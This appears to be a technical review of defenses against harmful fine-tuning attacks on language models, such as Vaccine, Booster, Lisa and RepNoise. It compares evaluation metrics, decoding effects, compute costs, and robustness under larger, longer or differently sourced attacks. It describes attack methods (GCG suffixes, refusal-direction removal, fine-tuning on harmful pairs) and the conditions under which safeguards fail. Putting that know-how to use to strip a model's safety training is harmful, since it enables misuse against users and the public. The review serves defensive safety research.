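*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares human labels with eight ways of scoring harmfulness. It uses two attacks on Llama-2 and Llama-3. The first, GCG, adds an optimized string of characters to the request. The second removes the direction associated with refusal from the model's activations. The second attack scored far higher than GCG on all eight measures, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

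Smaller differences between models were less consistent across evaluation methods. By the human labels, GCG succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, with 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% to Llama-3. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation service. A researcher who used only one of these automated tools could have concluded that either model was safer, depending on the tool.

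The two tools made different kinds of errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's service flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that humans had not labeled as successful attacks. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Apparently, a moderation filter can flag a refusal because it names something dangerous.

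These errors matter for alignment-stage defenses because the defenses change how a model refuses. If one defended model produces long refusals that describe the danger and another produces short ones, a content filter may score the two models differently even though neither helps the attacker.

### Greedy decoding and random sampling

Experimenters have to choose how to turn a model's token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has adjusted how even they are. Deployed chatbots generally use sampling.

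*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a 2026 ICML paper, finds that after a harmful fine-tuning attack, a Booster-trained model can look safe under greedy decoding but answer harmful requests under random sampling. The attack moves probability from tokens that begin a refusal to tokens that begin a compliant answer, but a refusal token remains the most probable, so greedy decoding still selects it. The paper calls this "compliant leakage".

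Suppose an aligned model, given a harmful request, assigns 98% probability to a refusing first token and 2% to a complying one. An attack changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%. Greedy decoding produces a refusal before and after the attack. With sampling at temperature 1, the attacked model starts to comply in 40% of its replies, and a user who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one such reply (1 − 0.6⁵). Lowering the temperature to 0.7 makes the refusing token more likely, but the model still starts to comply in about 36% of its replies.

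If the model behaved this way on every request and completed every answer it started, its HS would be 0 under greedy decoding and 40 under sampling. One sampled answer per request is enough to estimate the sampling score, but not how many requests a user could get answered by trying repeatedly. That estimate requires several answers per request, and in this example the user could get almost all requests answered.

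Booster's penalty does little to prevent the leakage, because it covers every token of a harmful answer and simulates only one step of an attack. Small shifts in the opening token can add up over a real attack. Booster may also make a compliant opening more dangerous once sampled, because it leaves the rest of a harmful answer fairly probable.

*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* adds a second defense during the user's fine-tuning. This defense trains directly against the shift from refusal tokens to compliance tokens throughout a multi-step attack, and it consistently reduced harmfulness under random sampling.

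Sampling does not make every safety-trained model comply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) sampled twelve answers to each harmful request from instruction-tuned chat models at various sampling settings. At most 9% of requests got a compliant answer in at least one of the twelve samples. For some models with added safety training, 20% to 30% of samples had a different label from the greedy answer, but every change was between refusing and redirecting the user to something safe. These models had not been attacked with harmful fine-tuning, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about Booster. It suggests that random sampling is dangerous mainly when the model's preference for refusing has already been weakened.

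### Safer content and firmer refusals

When Akram and colleagues tested VaccineBooster, their combination of Vaccine and Booster, they measured how often the model declined and, separately, how harmful its output was, whether or not it declined. A provider that filters outputs may care more about harmful content, while one whose assistant has to decline visibly may care more about refusals.

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of eight phrases, such as "I cannot" or "illegal". They measured harmful content with OpenAI's moderation service, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 in each category of harm. They then averaged the highest category score from each answer. Before the attack, all the models refused all ten test requests.

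| Method | Refusals after attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Booster alone | 50% | 0.401 |
| Vaccine alone | 30% | 0.411 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 40% | 0.329 |

The test is too small to establish the suggested trade-off between Vaccine's safer content and Booster's firmer refusals. Akram and colleagues calculate that about a third of the time, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between five refusals and two (p = 0.35). The main comparison used one training run per method and one answer per request, sampled at temperature 0.7 without a fixed random seed. When the researchers retrained and retested VaccineBooster with the same settings, it refused four requests, one fewer than Booster.

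The penalty strength is another reason to doubt the claim about Booster. Akram and colleagues set λ to 0.001, one hundredth of the value at which Booster had already lost most of its benefit in the original sweep. Their "Booster alone" model may therefore be close to ordinary SFT. VaccineBooster should likewise be almost identical to Vaccine alone, so the gap of 0.096 between their moderation scores may be mostly noise.

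The evidence that Vaccine's perturbation makes content safer is slightly stronger. Raising its strength from 2 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.329 to 0.221, but the score barely changed at lower strengths. Raising Booster's λ to 0.1 also lowered the score, to 0.283, which doesn't fit a clean division of roles between the two.

The metrics also don't cleanly separate refusals from harmful answers. An answer that gives instructions but adds that the act is illegal counts as a refusal. Three of the ten requests concern weapons, explosives or toxic gas, and OpenAI's moderation service sometimes flags refusals of such requests. A model that refuses more could therefore get a worse moderation score without writing anything more harmful.

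A third metric, a keyword count, performed worst. It adds ten points for each harm-related word in an answer. Akram and colleagues show that a polite refusal containing "address", "harmful" and "illegal" scores 30, while dangerous instructions that avoid the listed words score 0. The average keyword score fell after the attack for two of the three methods because the models stopped using words common in refusals.

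### Measurements to report together

A sound test would label each answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text, and separately score how harmful its content is. It would do this before and after the attack, so that readers can tell a model that was well aligned at the start from one that resists the attack.

A good evaluation would draw several answers for each request at the temperature the provider plans to use. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful requests at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Relying on a single answer misclassified 7.6% of requests, and the paper recommends at least three answers per request. The results should include the average compliance rate and the share of requests that got at least one compliant answer.

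Measuring the randomness of training requires fine-tuning the model again, because repeated sampling doesn't capture it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of each model on the same data, changing only the random seed. Harmfulness always rose, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. With 1,000 test requests, the standard error of an HS is at most 1.6 points, so a nine-point difference between training seeds would matter far more than the choice of requests within one benchmark.

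The choice of benchmark can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8K. Its rate of harmful answers was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. Testing with a second source of requests would be especially useful for Vaccine and Booster, since most of their tests rely on BeaverTails throughout.

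At least two judges should score the same answers, and people should check a sample of the cases where the judges disagree. With 1,000 requests, five answers per request and three training seeds, each method would need 15,000 answers and 30,000 judgments for every attack setting, compared with the usual 1,000 of each. The evaluation could use fewer requests, since Akram and colleagues estimate that about forty per condition would be enough to distinguish refusal rates of 50% and 20%, though distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred.

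## What the defenses cost and what the low-cost claim assumes

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues describe the extra computation of an alignment-stage defense as a one-time cost, because one aligned model can serve "millions of fine-tuning requests", whereas a defense such as Lisa adds computation to each request. The Vaccine and T-Vaccine papers make the same argument. The argument depends on how much computation alignment takes and how many fine-tuning jobs share each aligned model.

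### Measured time and memory

Huang and colleagues measured each method on Llama2-7B at their default settings, with 10,000 alignment steps and 2,000 steps for the user's job.

| Method | Alignment time (h) | Relative to SFT | Alignment memory (GB) | Time per user job (h) | Memory per user job (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 0.54 | 1.0 | 49.3 | 0.10 | 40.0 |
| Vaccine | 1.06 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 0.10 | 40.0 |
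| Booster | 1.86 | 3.4 | 57.9 | 0.10 | 40.0 |
| RepNoise | 2.69 | 5.0 | 72.5 | 0.10 | 40.0 |
| Lisa | 0.54 | 1.0 | 49.3 | 0.10 | 45.4 |

Alignment time depends mostly on the number of passes per step, where one pass runs a batch forward and backward through the model. SFT makes one pass per step, Vaccine two and Booster three. Booster takes 3.4 times as long as SFT, slightly more than its three passes would suggest. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on selecting alignment data, reports measured ratios of 2.0 for Vaccine and 3.0 for Booster.

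RepNoise's running time is harder to predict because the method also compares activations with noise at every layer. It took 5.0 times as long as SFT in the Booster paper, 3.3 times as long in the Pharmacist paper, and 2.2 to 2.4 times as long on OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters in the Vaccine paper.

Perturbing only on every hundredth step removed almost all of Vaccine's extra time and barely changed the harmful score. The average step took 0.131 seconds, compared with 0.249 for ordinary Vaccine and 0.129 for SFT.

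Huang and colleagues attribute Booster's extra 8.5 GB of memory to storing three gradients and a batch of harmful data. With LoRA, the three gradients would take only 0.2 GB, given the earlier estimate of about 17 million LoRA weights and four bytes per weight. The rest may come from activations that the model stores while processing the harmful data.

### Break-even with a per-job defense

In the table, Lisa adds about 5 GB of memory to each user job but no time, because the increase is too small to show after rounding. *Lisa* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, reports that 1,000 training steps took 125.11 seconds with Lisa and 115.53 with SFT, an increase of 8.3%. Most of the extra time comes from computing a penalty that keeps the weights from moving too far when training switches between safety data and user data.

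An alignment-stage defense breaks even with a per-job defense after N jobs, where

N = extra alignment time / extra time per job.

Booster increases alignment time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours, a difference of 1.32 hours. Lisa adds 8.3% to each 0.10-hour job, or about 30 seconds. Booster therefore takes less total time than Lisa after about 160 jobs. For Vaccine the number is about 63, and for RepNoise it is about 260. If every job were ten times as long, Booster would take less total time than Lisa after about 16 jobs.

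These figures assume that Lisa and SFT run the same total number of steps. By default, Lisa uses 100 of every 1,000 steps for safety data, leaving 10% fewer steps for the user's data. Training on the user's data for the full 2,000 steps would take about 2,220 steps in all. Each job would then take 20% longer than with SFT, and Booster would break even after about 65 jobs.

A busy service would quickly exceed any of these numbers, so the one-time argument holds at this scale. But the savings are modest. Over 10,000 jobs, which take roughly 1,000 hours of fine-tuning, Lisa would add about 83 hours in total and Booster would add 1.32 hours.

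Memory can't be averaged over jobs in the same way, because a job either fits on a GPU or doesn't. Lisa's extra 5 GB makes no difference on a 48 GB card that runs one job at a time, since the job needs only 45.4 GB. It matters if the provider wants to run several jobs on one card, or if a longer task already fills the memory. A provider short of memory for user jobs therefore has a better reason to prefer Booster than one short of time.

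Booster's accuracy is a stronger argument for it than its compute requirements. Across the four tasks in the Booster paper, Booster and Lisa had nearly the same average harmful score, 14.6 and 15.0, but Booster's average accuracy was 60.7 and Lisa's was 57.2. But Lisa keeps repeating the safety training during a long fine-tuning job, while Booster adds no protection after alignment. With 2,000 GSM8K user examples, Lisa's harmful score was 9.8 and Booster's was 38.5.

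An alignment-stage defense can also slow each fine-tuning job in a way that timing a fixed number of steps doesn't reveal. For example, a model aligned with Vaccine needed twice as many steps to reach 93% accuracy on SST2. A customer who trains to a target accuracy could lose far more time this way than Lisa's 8.3%. The accuracy gap was small, so the doubling may be partly noise, but any real slowdown would affect every job.

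### How much memory Vaccine needs

The Vaccine and T-Vaccine papers differ much less in their measurements of Vaccine's memory use than in how they describe it. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues report a slight increase of about 0.1 GB over SFT, while in the T-Vaccine paper, Liu and colleagues say Vaccine has a significant memory overhead.

| Source of measurement | Batch size | LoRA rank | SFT (GB) | Vaccine (GB) | Increase (GB) |
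|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine paper | 5 | 8 | 38.45 | 38.57 | 0.12 |
| T-Vaccine paper | 10 | 8 | 33.76 | 34.25 | 0.49 |
| Booster paper | 10 | 32 | 49.33 | 50.52 | 1.19 |

All three papers used Llama2-7B, and the largest memory increase is 2.4%. Vaccine has to store a shift for every entry of every layer's embedding. For a batch of five 100-token examples, at two bytes per number, the shifts take 5 × 100 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes, or about 0.13 GB. Ten 200-token examples would need about 0.52 GB. The papers don't report text lengths, but plausible lengths give roughly the increases that the first two papers measured.

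Liu and colleagues attribute Vaccine's memory use to storing activations and gradients for all layers, as well as the shifts for all layers. Ordinary SFT with LoRA matrices in every layer also stores the activations and gradients, so the only extra memory Vaccine needs is for the shifts.

T-Vaccine freezes most layers, so it needed only 23.45 GB of memory, 10.8 GB less than Vaccine and 10.3 GB less than SFT. Ordinary SFT could probably save a similar amount by training only eight layers at a time. In the same test, RepNoise needed 45.28 GB and TAR needed 45.50 GB because both also hold activations for harmful data.

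The number of layers that T-Vaccine trains at once determines whether it fits on a 24 GB consumer card. It used 20.97 GB with five layers, 23.45 GB with eight and 25.19 GB with ten, so the default of eight is close to the card's limit. T-Vaccine was also slower than Vaccine in the Pharmacist experiments, taking 7.27 hours compared with 6.02, so it suits a provider with small GPUs better than one with little time.

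### From short LoRA training to production alignment

Booster's overhead looks small partly because the alignment stage in these experiments is small. That stage trains LoRA matrices on 5,000 examples and takes about half an hour with SFT. A commercial provider's safety training may involve far more data, full-parameter fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

If Booster replaced all of a provider's production safety training, the GPU-hours it adds would grow with the length of that training. For example, if the training takes 10,000 GPU-hours, Booster would take 3.4 times as many, adding about 24,000. The provider would then need about three million fine-tuning jobs of the size tested here to match Lisa's total, so "millions of fine-tuning requests" would be the minimum for saving any time.

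Memory use could also grow. With full-parameter fine-tuning, one extra gradient for a seven-billion-weight model takes about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, compared with less than 0.1 GB for the LoRA matrices. An implementation could sum the gradients instead of storing all three, but it would still need to keep enough information to undo the simulated harmful step.

The extra memory and training time are harder to estimate for reinforcement learning. The Vaccine and T-Vaccine papers both acknowledge that their experiments used only SFT and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has to keep several models in memory. RLHF also spends much of its time generating answers, so training with a second pass might take less than twice as long.

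A provider could instead add the defense as a short final stage after its normal safety training. The cost would then stay near the published figures, but the protection might be weaker than reported. RepNoise worked well when Rosati and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already aligned. In the same tests, Vaccine lowered the harmfulness score from 0.47 to 0.28 after the weakest attack, but its scores after the other five attacks were within 0.03 of the undefended model's.

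### The harmful dataset

The reported times leave out the work of collecting harmful examples. Vaccine needs none, T-Vaccine uses 200 to choose layers, and Booster uses 5,000 by default. Huang and colleagues point out that such data is available in public datasets like BeaverTails. These datasets cover common kinds of harm, but a provider worried about a more specialized kind would have to write or generate its own examples and check them.

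RepNoise needs more preparation because its examples come in matched pairs. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists the high cost of constructing these pairs as a limitation. Booster draws its safe and harmful batches separately, so its examples don't have to match.

Booster appears to need surprisingly few harmful examples. Huang and colleagues varied the number and attacked each model with the usual SST2 mixture.

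| Harmful examples in alignment | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.9 | 94.2 |
| 10 | 61.0 | 93.1 |
| 20 | 54.0 | 93.8 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 91.9 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 93.0 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 93.2 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 93.5 |

Using more than 50 examples helped little further, but using 20 or fewer made the model much less safe than the undefended baseline, which scored 33.7. Huang and colleagues explain that five examples are too few to simulate a harmful step accurately. That might make Booster useless, but it doesn't obviously explain why Booster would do worse than ordinary SFT.

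Memorization could explain the damage. If training still ran for 10,000 steps with batches of ten, the model trained on each of 20 harmful examples about 5,000 times. Learning the harmful answers would satisfy Booster's penalty by bringing the model to a point where the loss is flat, as in the one-weight example. This would be harder with thousands of examples. The loss on the harmful examples after alignment would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report it for the small datasets.

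The low data requirement also depends on the defender and the attacker drawing examples from the same distribution, in which case 50 may be enough to represent the attack. A provider can't sample a future attacker's data, and Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise did not protect against an attack set from a different source.

### The amount of alignment data

Vaccine and Booster both need many safe answers. With 1,000 user examples, cutting the alignment dataset from 5,000 to 500 raised Booster's harmful score from 8.3 to 26.6 and Vaccine's from 28.3 to 60.2. Accuracy on SST2 changed by less than a point.

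The smaller dataset probably also meant less training. If Huang and colleagues kept the usual 20 epochs, alignment took 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, and the test can't separate the effect of fewer examples from that of fewer steps. Booster's alignment would then have taken about 0.19 hours, while Vaccine's took 1.06 hours with 5,000 examples and was about as safe. A provider with little time might therefore do better with Booster on a small dataset than with Vaccine on a large one.

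### Tuning and repeating alignment

The one-time overhead is for a single alignment run with settings already known to work. The same configuration has to work for every later customer, even though Booster's best settings vary by task.

Finding that configuration can take longer than the final run. To test one setting, a provider has to align a model and then attack it, which takes 1.95 hours in the Booster paper's setup, not counting scoring. Trying 12 settings would take about 23 hours. Testing four settings for Lisa would take less than half an hour, because every test could start from the same aligned model. When search time is included, Booster needs about 2,700 jobs, instead of 160, to break even with Lisa. Lisa's settings can also change from one customer to the next.

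The provider has to repeat alignment for every new base model, and perhaps the search for good settings too, since these have not carried over reliably between experiments. At the scale of these experiments, this takes little compute. It would be a bigger problem with production-scale alignment and frequent model releases, because the compute spent on each version would be spread over fewer fine-tuning jobs.

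Updates to alignment-stage defenses also reach customers more slowly. If the provider discovers a new kind of harmful data, it can add examples to Lisa's safety data before the next fine-tuning job. With Booster, it has to align the model again, and customers who fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat their fine-tuning to benefit.

### Selecting alignment data with Pharmacist

Pharmacist reduces the cost of alignment by choosing which safe answers to train on. It gives each example i a weight γᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and looks for the weights that minimize

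f(w* − α∇h(w*)).

Here w* is the model's parameters after training on the weighted examples, h is the loss on 200 harmful examples, and f is the loss on 200 held-out safe answers. The method therefore searches for training data that leaves the model likely to give safe answers even after a simulated harmful step.

Training a new model for every choice of weights would take too long, so Pharmacist approximates w* with one training step from a partly aligned model w₀:

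w* ≈ w₀ − η Σᵢ γᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient on example i. Raising γᵢ moves the model further along −gᵢ. If gᵢ points in a similar direction to the gradient of f after the harmful step, this lowers f, so Pharmacist raises the example's weight. The approximation ignores how the change affects the harmful gradient itself. Pharmacist then keeps the highest-ranked examples.

Liu and colleagues selected 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples and compared them with a random 5,000 and the full dataset. They attacked each Llama2-7B model with 1,000 GSM8K examples, a tenth of them harmful. Each of the first three results columns gives the harmful score, followed by the fine-tune accuracy.

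| Defense | All data | Random 5,000 | Selected 5,000 | Hours, all data | Hours, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 62.5 / 12.7 | 65.1 / 12.6 | 61.3 / 13.6 | 3.01 | 1.29 |
| Vaccine | 52.0 / 10.8 | 57.3 / 11.5 | 53.8 / 14.0 | 6.02 | 2.58 |
| T-Vaccine | 54.6 / 11.1 | 52.4 / 11.5 | 51.3 / 12.2 | 7.27 | 3.08 |
| Booster | 61.4 / 12.5 | 65.1 / 13.0 | 63.4 / 14.8 | 9.18 | 3.95 |
| RepNoise | 67.1 / 10.4 | 66.5 / 12.6 | 64.5 / 13.9 | 9.96 | 4.30 |

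Training on either selected or random data took about 57% less time because both used 57% fewer examples. Pharmacist's own contribution is its improvement over random data, which lowered the harmful score by 1.1 to 3.8 points and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points. These gains are small for a single run, but they appear with all five methods. Compared with the full dataset, selection improved accuracy with every method but raised the harmful score for Vaccine and Booster.

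Selecting the data took 3.87 hours. Selection shortens a Booster alignment run by 5.23 hours, so it saves time overall from the first run. It shortens an SFT run by only 1.72 hours, so it takes three runs to make up the time spent on selection. Liu and colleagues call selection a one-time cost because other people can download the chosen examples and use them to align different models. They haven't shown that the same selection works across models, because they selected the data again with each model in their tests on Gemma and Qwen.

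Booster also did badly in the table. With all the data, it took three times as long as SFT, and its harmful score was only 1.1 points lower. The defense worked much better in the Booster paper. Liu and colleagues used that paper's default settings but aligned their models on ordinary BeaverTails answers instead of the enriched version.

In another of their experiments, switching to better alignment data improved safety far more than any of the defenses did, with less than half as many training steps. They trained the SFT baseline on 5,018 examples from the enriched version, using the same model, training settings and attack. Its harmful score was 19.1, compared with 62.5 for SFT on the 11,604 ordinary examples, and its accuracy was 1.5 points higher. This supports the earlier explanation for why SFT baselines differ so much between papers.

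## Results under larger, longer and unfamiliar attacks

The standard test fine-tunes a model at a low learning rate on 1,000 user examples, 100 of which are harmful pairs from the same source as the defender's data. Real customers may upload more data or need longer training, and an attacker's examples could come from any source. Vaccine and Booster protect less under most of these changes, although the evidence is much stronger for some changes than for others.

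### More harmful examples and more user data

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues ran two sweeps on SST2. They raised the harmful ratio p with 1,000 user examples in the first, and the sample number n with p fixed at 10% in the second. The table combines the harmful scores from both sweeps, ordered by number of harmful pairs.

| Harmful pairs | User examples (n) | Harmful share (p) | SFT baseline | Vaccine | Booster |
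|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 10% | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 15% | 49.3 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 150 | 1,500 | 10% | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

As p rose from 5% to 20%, Booster's harmful score rose from 4.8 to 25.5 and Vaccine's from 12.1 to 55.2. Huang and colleagues call this rise "the common weakness of the alignment-stage solutions". With 2,500 user examples, Vaccine was about as unsafe as the SFT baseline, and Booster gave unsafe answers to half of the harmful requests.

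Both defenses delay the damage on this task, which is weak resistance in Rosati and colleagues' terms. Booster's harmful score with 2,000 user examples matched the baseline's with 1,000, so the attack needed about twice the data and steps to do the same harm. Vaccine's delay was shorter, since its score with 2,500 examples matched the baseline's with 2,000.

The same number of harmful pairs did more damage when the dataset was larger. With 200 harmful pairs, Booster's score was 25.5 when n was 1,000 and 33.6 when n was 2,000. The table allows this comparison at 50, 150 and 200 pairs, and all three methods, as well as RepNoise and Lisa, did worse with the larger dataset each time.

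This is a little surprising, because the model trains on each harmful pair 20 times in either case and the extra movie reviews are harmless. Booster's harmful score after fine-tuning on 1,000 clean reviews was only 1.9. The optimizer may be responsible, because AdamW corrects for gradient size. A batch with one harmful example can therefore move the weights about as far as a batch with two, especially once the model has learned the reviews and they contribute little gradient. A larger dataset means more steps, and so more movement toward harmful answers.

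A provider may be able to screen out uploads more easily when a fifth of the data is harmful, but that doesn't help with growth in n. In the sweep over n, Booster's harmful score rose from 3.8 to 50.9 even though the harmful share stayed at 10%.

Booster's advantage over Vaccine also depends on the task. When Huang and colleagues varied the number of examples from 500 to 2,000 on GSM8K, Booster and Vaccine had almost the same average harmful score (17.4 and 18.1). With 2,000 examples, Vaccine was slightly safer, scoring 36.9 to Booster's 38.5, while the SFT baseline scored 58.6. Booster was still more accurate on average (18.0 compared with 14.8).

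Nguyen and colleagues repeated both kinds of sweep on GSM8K, using their non-overlapping data and averaging over three runs. Booster's harmful score rose from 1.8 to 13.5 when p increased fivefold, from 5% to 25%, and from 1.6 to 44.5 when n increased fivefold, from 500 to 2,500, with p at 20%. Vaccine gave some protection at low harmful ratios (a score of 7.2 against the baseline's 10.7 when p was 5%) but none at high ones (29.3 against 27.9 when p was 25%).

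These reruns also help address the concern that overlap between the alignment, attack and test data may have inflated Booster's original results. With 20% harmful data on SST2, Booster's harmful score was 41% of the baseline's in the Booster paper and 39% in the rerun without overlap. Vaccine did worse in the rerun, where its score rose from 89% of the baseline's to 122%.

### Higher learning rates and more epochs

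*Antidote* argues that existing defenses fail at the training settings customers need. The paper proposes a competing method, but its first author, Tiansheng Huang, also led the work on Vaccine and Booster, and so has less reason than an outside rival to understate Vaccine's performance. The paper doesn't test Booster.

The experiments fine-tune Llama2-7B on 5,000 GSM8K user examples, including 1,000 harmful pairs, ten times the usual number. The table gives the harmful score, followed by the fine-tune accuracy, after 20 epochs at each learning rate.

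| Learning rate | SFT baseline | Vaccine | RepNoise | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 / 4.3 | 46.5 / 1.8 | 52.5 / 4.8 | 52.3 / 4.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3 / 14.0 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 70.1 / 12.6 | 55.0 / 5.7 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 / 23.1 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 64.4 / 13.6 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8 / 21.9 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 73.2 / 21.9 |
| 10⁻³ | 79.8 / 23.3 | 77.5 / 25.8 | 75.5 / 24.7 | 77.3 / 24.7 |

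Vaccine was 6.3 points safer than the baseline at the lowest rate and 4.3 points safer at the next lowest. At 10⁻⁵, the rate used in the Booster paper, it was less than a point safer. RepNoise was within about a point of the baseline at these three rates.

Customers who lowered the learning rate to keep Vaccine's small benefit would lose accuracy, which more than doubled between rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Accuracy barely changed above 10⁻⁵, so the claim that good accuracy requires a large learning rate holds only up to that rate. A provider could therefore cap the rate at 10⁻⁵ without hurting customers' accuracy on this task.

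The paper also reports results for different numbers of epochs, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. After one epoch, the harmful scores were 76.5 for the baseline, 75.8 for Vaccine and 76.3 for RepNoise. Both defended models scored around 80 from the fifth epoch to the fortieth. Vaccine's accuracy peaked at 26.0 after five epochs and fell to 22.6 after forty. Since one epoch did most of the damage, this test provides little evidence about whether long training gradually weakens a defense.

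A bigger problem is that these models were never very safe. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, they had learned almost no math, yet they answered about half of the harmful requests unsafely. This is probably because they were aligned on ordinary BeaverTails answers, as in the Vaccine paper, instead of the enriched set.

In the same paper, neither defense lowered the harmful score under a much smaller attack, which used only 100 SST2 examples, 20 of them harmful. The scores were 65.5 for the baseline, 66.4 for Vaccine and 66.5 for RepNoise. In the Booster paper, Vaccine scored 4.5 after an attack with 50 harmful pairs, so the amount of harmful data can't explain why it did so badly in the smaller attack. The likelier causes are the weaker alignment data and the learning rate, which was ten times higher.

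Nguyen and colleagues ran a fairer test, because their aligned models were safe to begin with. They fine-tuned on GSM8K with 20% harmful data and varied one setting at a time. Booster's harmful score rose substantially between 10 and 100 epochs, and rose quickly with the learning rate. Antibody, which also reduces the weight of suspicious examples during the user's training, kept the score below 10 for every number of epochs tested. Its score began to climb at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which they list as a limitation.

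Booster's sensitivity to the learning rate is consistent with its design. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the estimated maximum length of a real step is ten times the earlier figure, or about 0.4. That is about four times the length of the simulated step, so a single update could move the model out of the region that Booster flattened.

A provider that fixes the learning rate and the number of epochs can treat these results as a guide to what it should allow.

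### Harmful data from another source

*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested alignment-stage defenses when the provider's and the user's harmful data came from different sources. The provider's harmful requests, paired with both harmful and refusing answers, came from a dataset built for latent adversarial training, while the user's harmful data came from BeaverTails. The attack fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on a 1,000-example GSM8K set that was 10% harmful.

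| Method | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 57.2 | 37.9 |
| Vaccine | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| Booster | 58.1 | 40.0 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.4 | 77.5 |

Buffer-and-Reinforce is Ham and colleagues' own defense. During the user's training, the provider attaches a frozen adapter that already makes the model answer harmful requests, so the model learns little from harmful examples. The provider then removes this adapter and merges in another that strengthens refusals. Because the provider must control the user's training, the method isn't an option for open-weight models.

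Ham and colleagues say that alignment-stage defenses overfit to the provider's harmful data and generalize poorly to the user's. The experiment is weak evidence for this hypothesis, though the hypothesis is reasonable and fits RepNoise's earlier failure against an attack set from a different source.

The main gap is that Ham and colleagues don't report how the three defenses perform in the same setup when the attacker and defender draw their data from the same source. Without that comparison, the high harmful scores could have some cause other than overfitting. Overfitting also explains Vaccine's result poorly, because Vaccine never trains on harmful answers and so has less to overfit to, yet it scored about the same as the two defenses that do.

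In another test, they built Buffer-and-Reinforce with BeaverTails data, so that provider and user drew on the same collection. Its harmful score was 13.5, compared with 8.4 when they used data from the other source. They attribute this to the quality of the data, because BeaverTails produced a weaker version of the harmful adapter. For their method, at least, the choice of dataset mattered more than whether it matched the attack.

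The accuracies are hard to interpret too. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the chat model in the paper's main experiments, solved 62.8% of the math problems before any user fine-tuning. Models trained with the three alignment-stage defenses scored far below that, even after fine-tuning on math. Ham and colleagues say that alignment-stage training often leaves weights poorly suited to learning new tasks. But they list the model in this comparison as LLaMA3-8B, without "Instruct". If the defenses started from the pretrained version, much of the gap would come from the starting model. The paper doesn't include a model aligned by ordinary SFT from the same starting point, which would show how much of the gap the defenses caused.

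Poor tuning may also have affected these results. Ham and colleagues searched for good settings for six other defenses but report no search for these three. In their tests, raising the strength of Lisa's penalty on weight movement from 0.01, the value used in the Booster paper, to 10 lowered its harmful score from 73.6 to 26.8. Booster is at least as sensitive to its settings, so its score of 58.1 may reflect the choice of λ and α as much as the unfamiliar data.

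In a smaller test with unfamiliar data, Nguyen and colleagues added 100 harmful pairs from outside BeaverTails to the user's dataset and checked the scores that Antibody uses to weight examples. The harmful pairs still got lower scores than the benign ones, and the gap widened during training. This is encouraging for the weighting, but they don't report a harmful score for the attack, and Booster has no such weighting.

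A direct test would align one model with Booster, attack copies of it with equal amounts of harmful data from two sources, and compare each result with an SFT baseline. None of these papers includes such a test, so it is still mostly unknown how far Booster's protection carries over to other harmful data.

### How durable the published safeguards are

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examine whether defenses of this kind hold up as well as their papers claim. From several case studies, they conclude that such defenses are extremely hard to evaluate and that an evaluation can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models that the researchers have tested thoroughly.

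According to Huang and colleagues, the study suggests that two of these defenses, RepNoise and TAR, fail in some "corner attack cases". TAR trains a model against simulated attacks of many steps. Nguyen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a defense may work only with certain fine-tuning settings. They also credit it with pointing out the overlapping datasets in earlier work.

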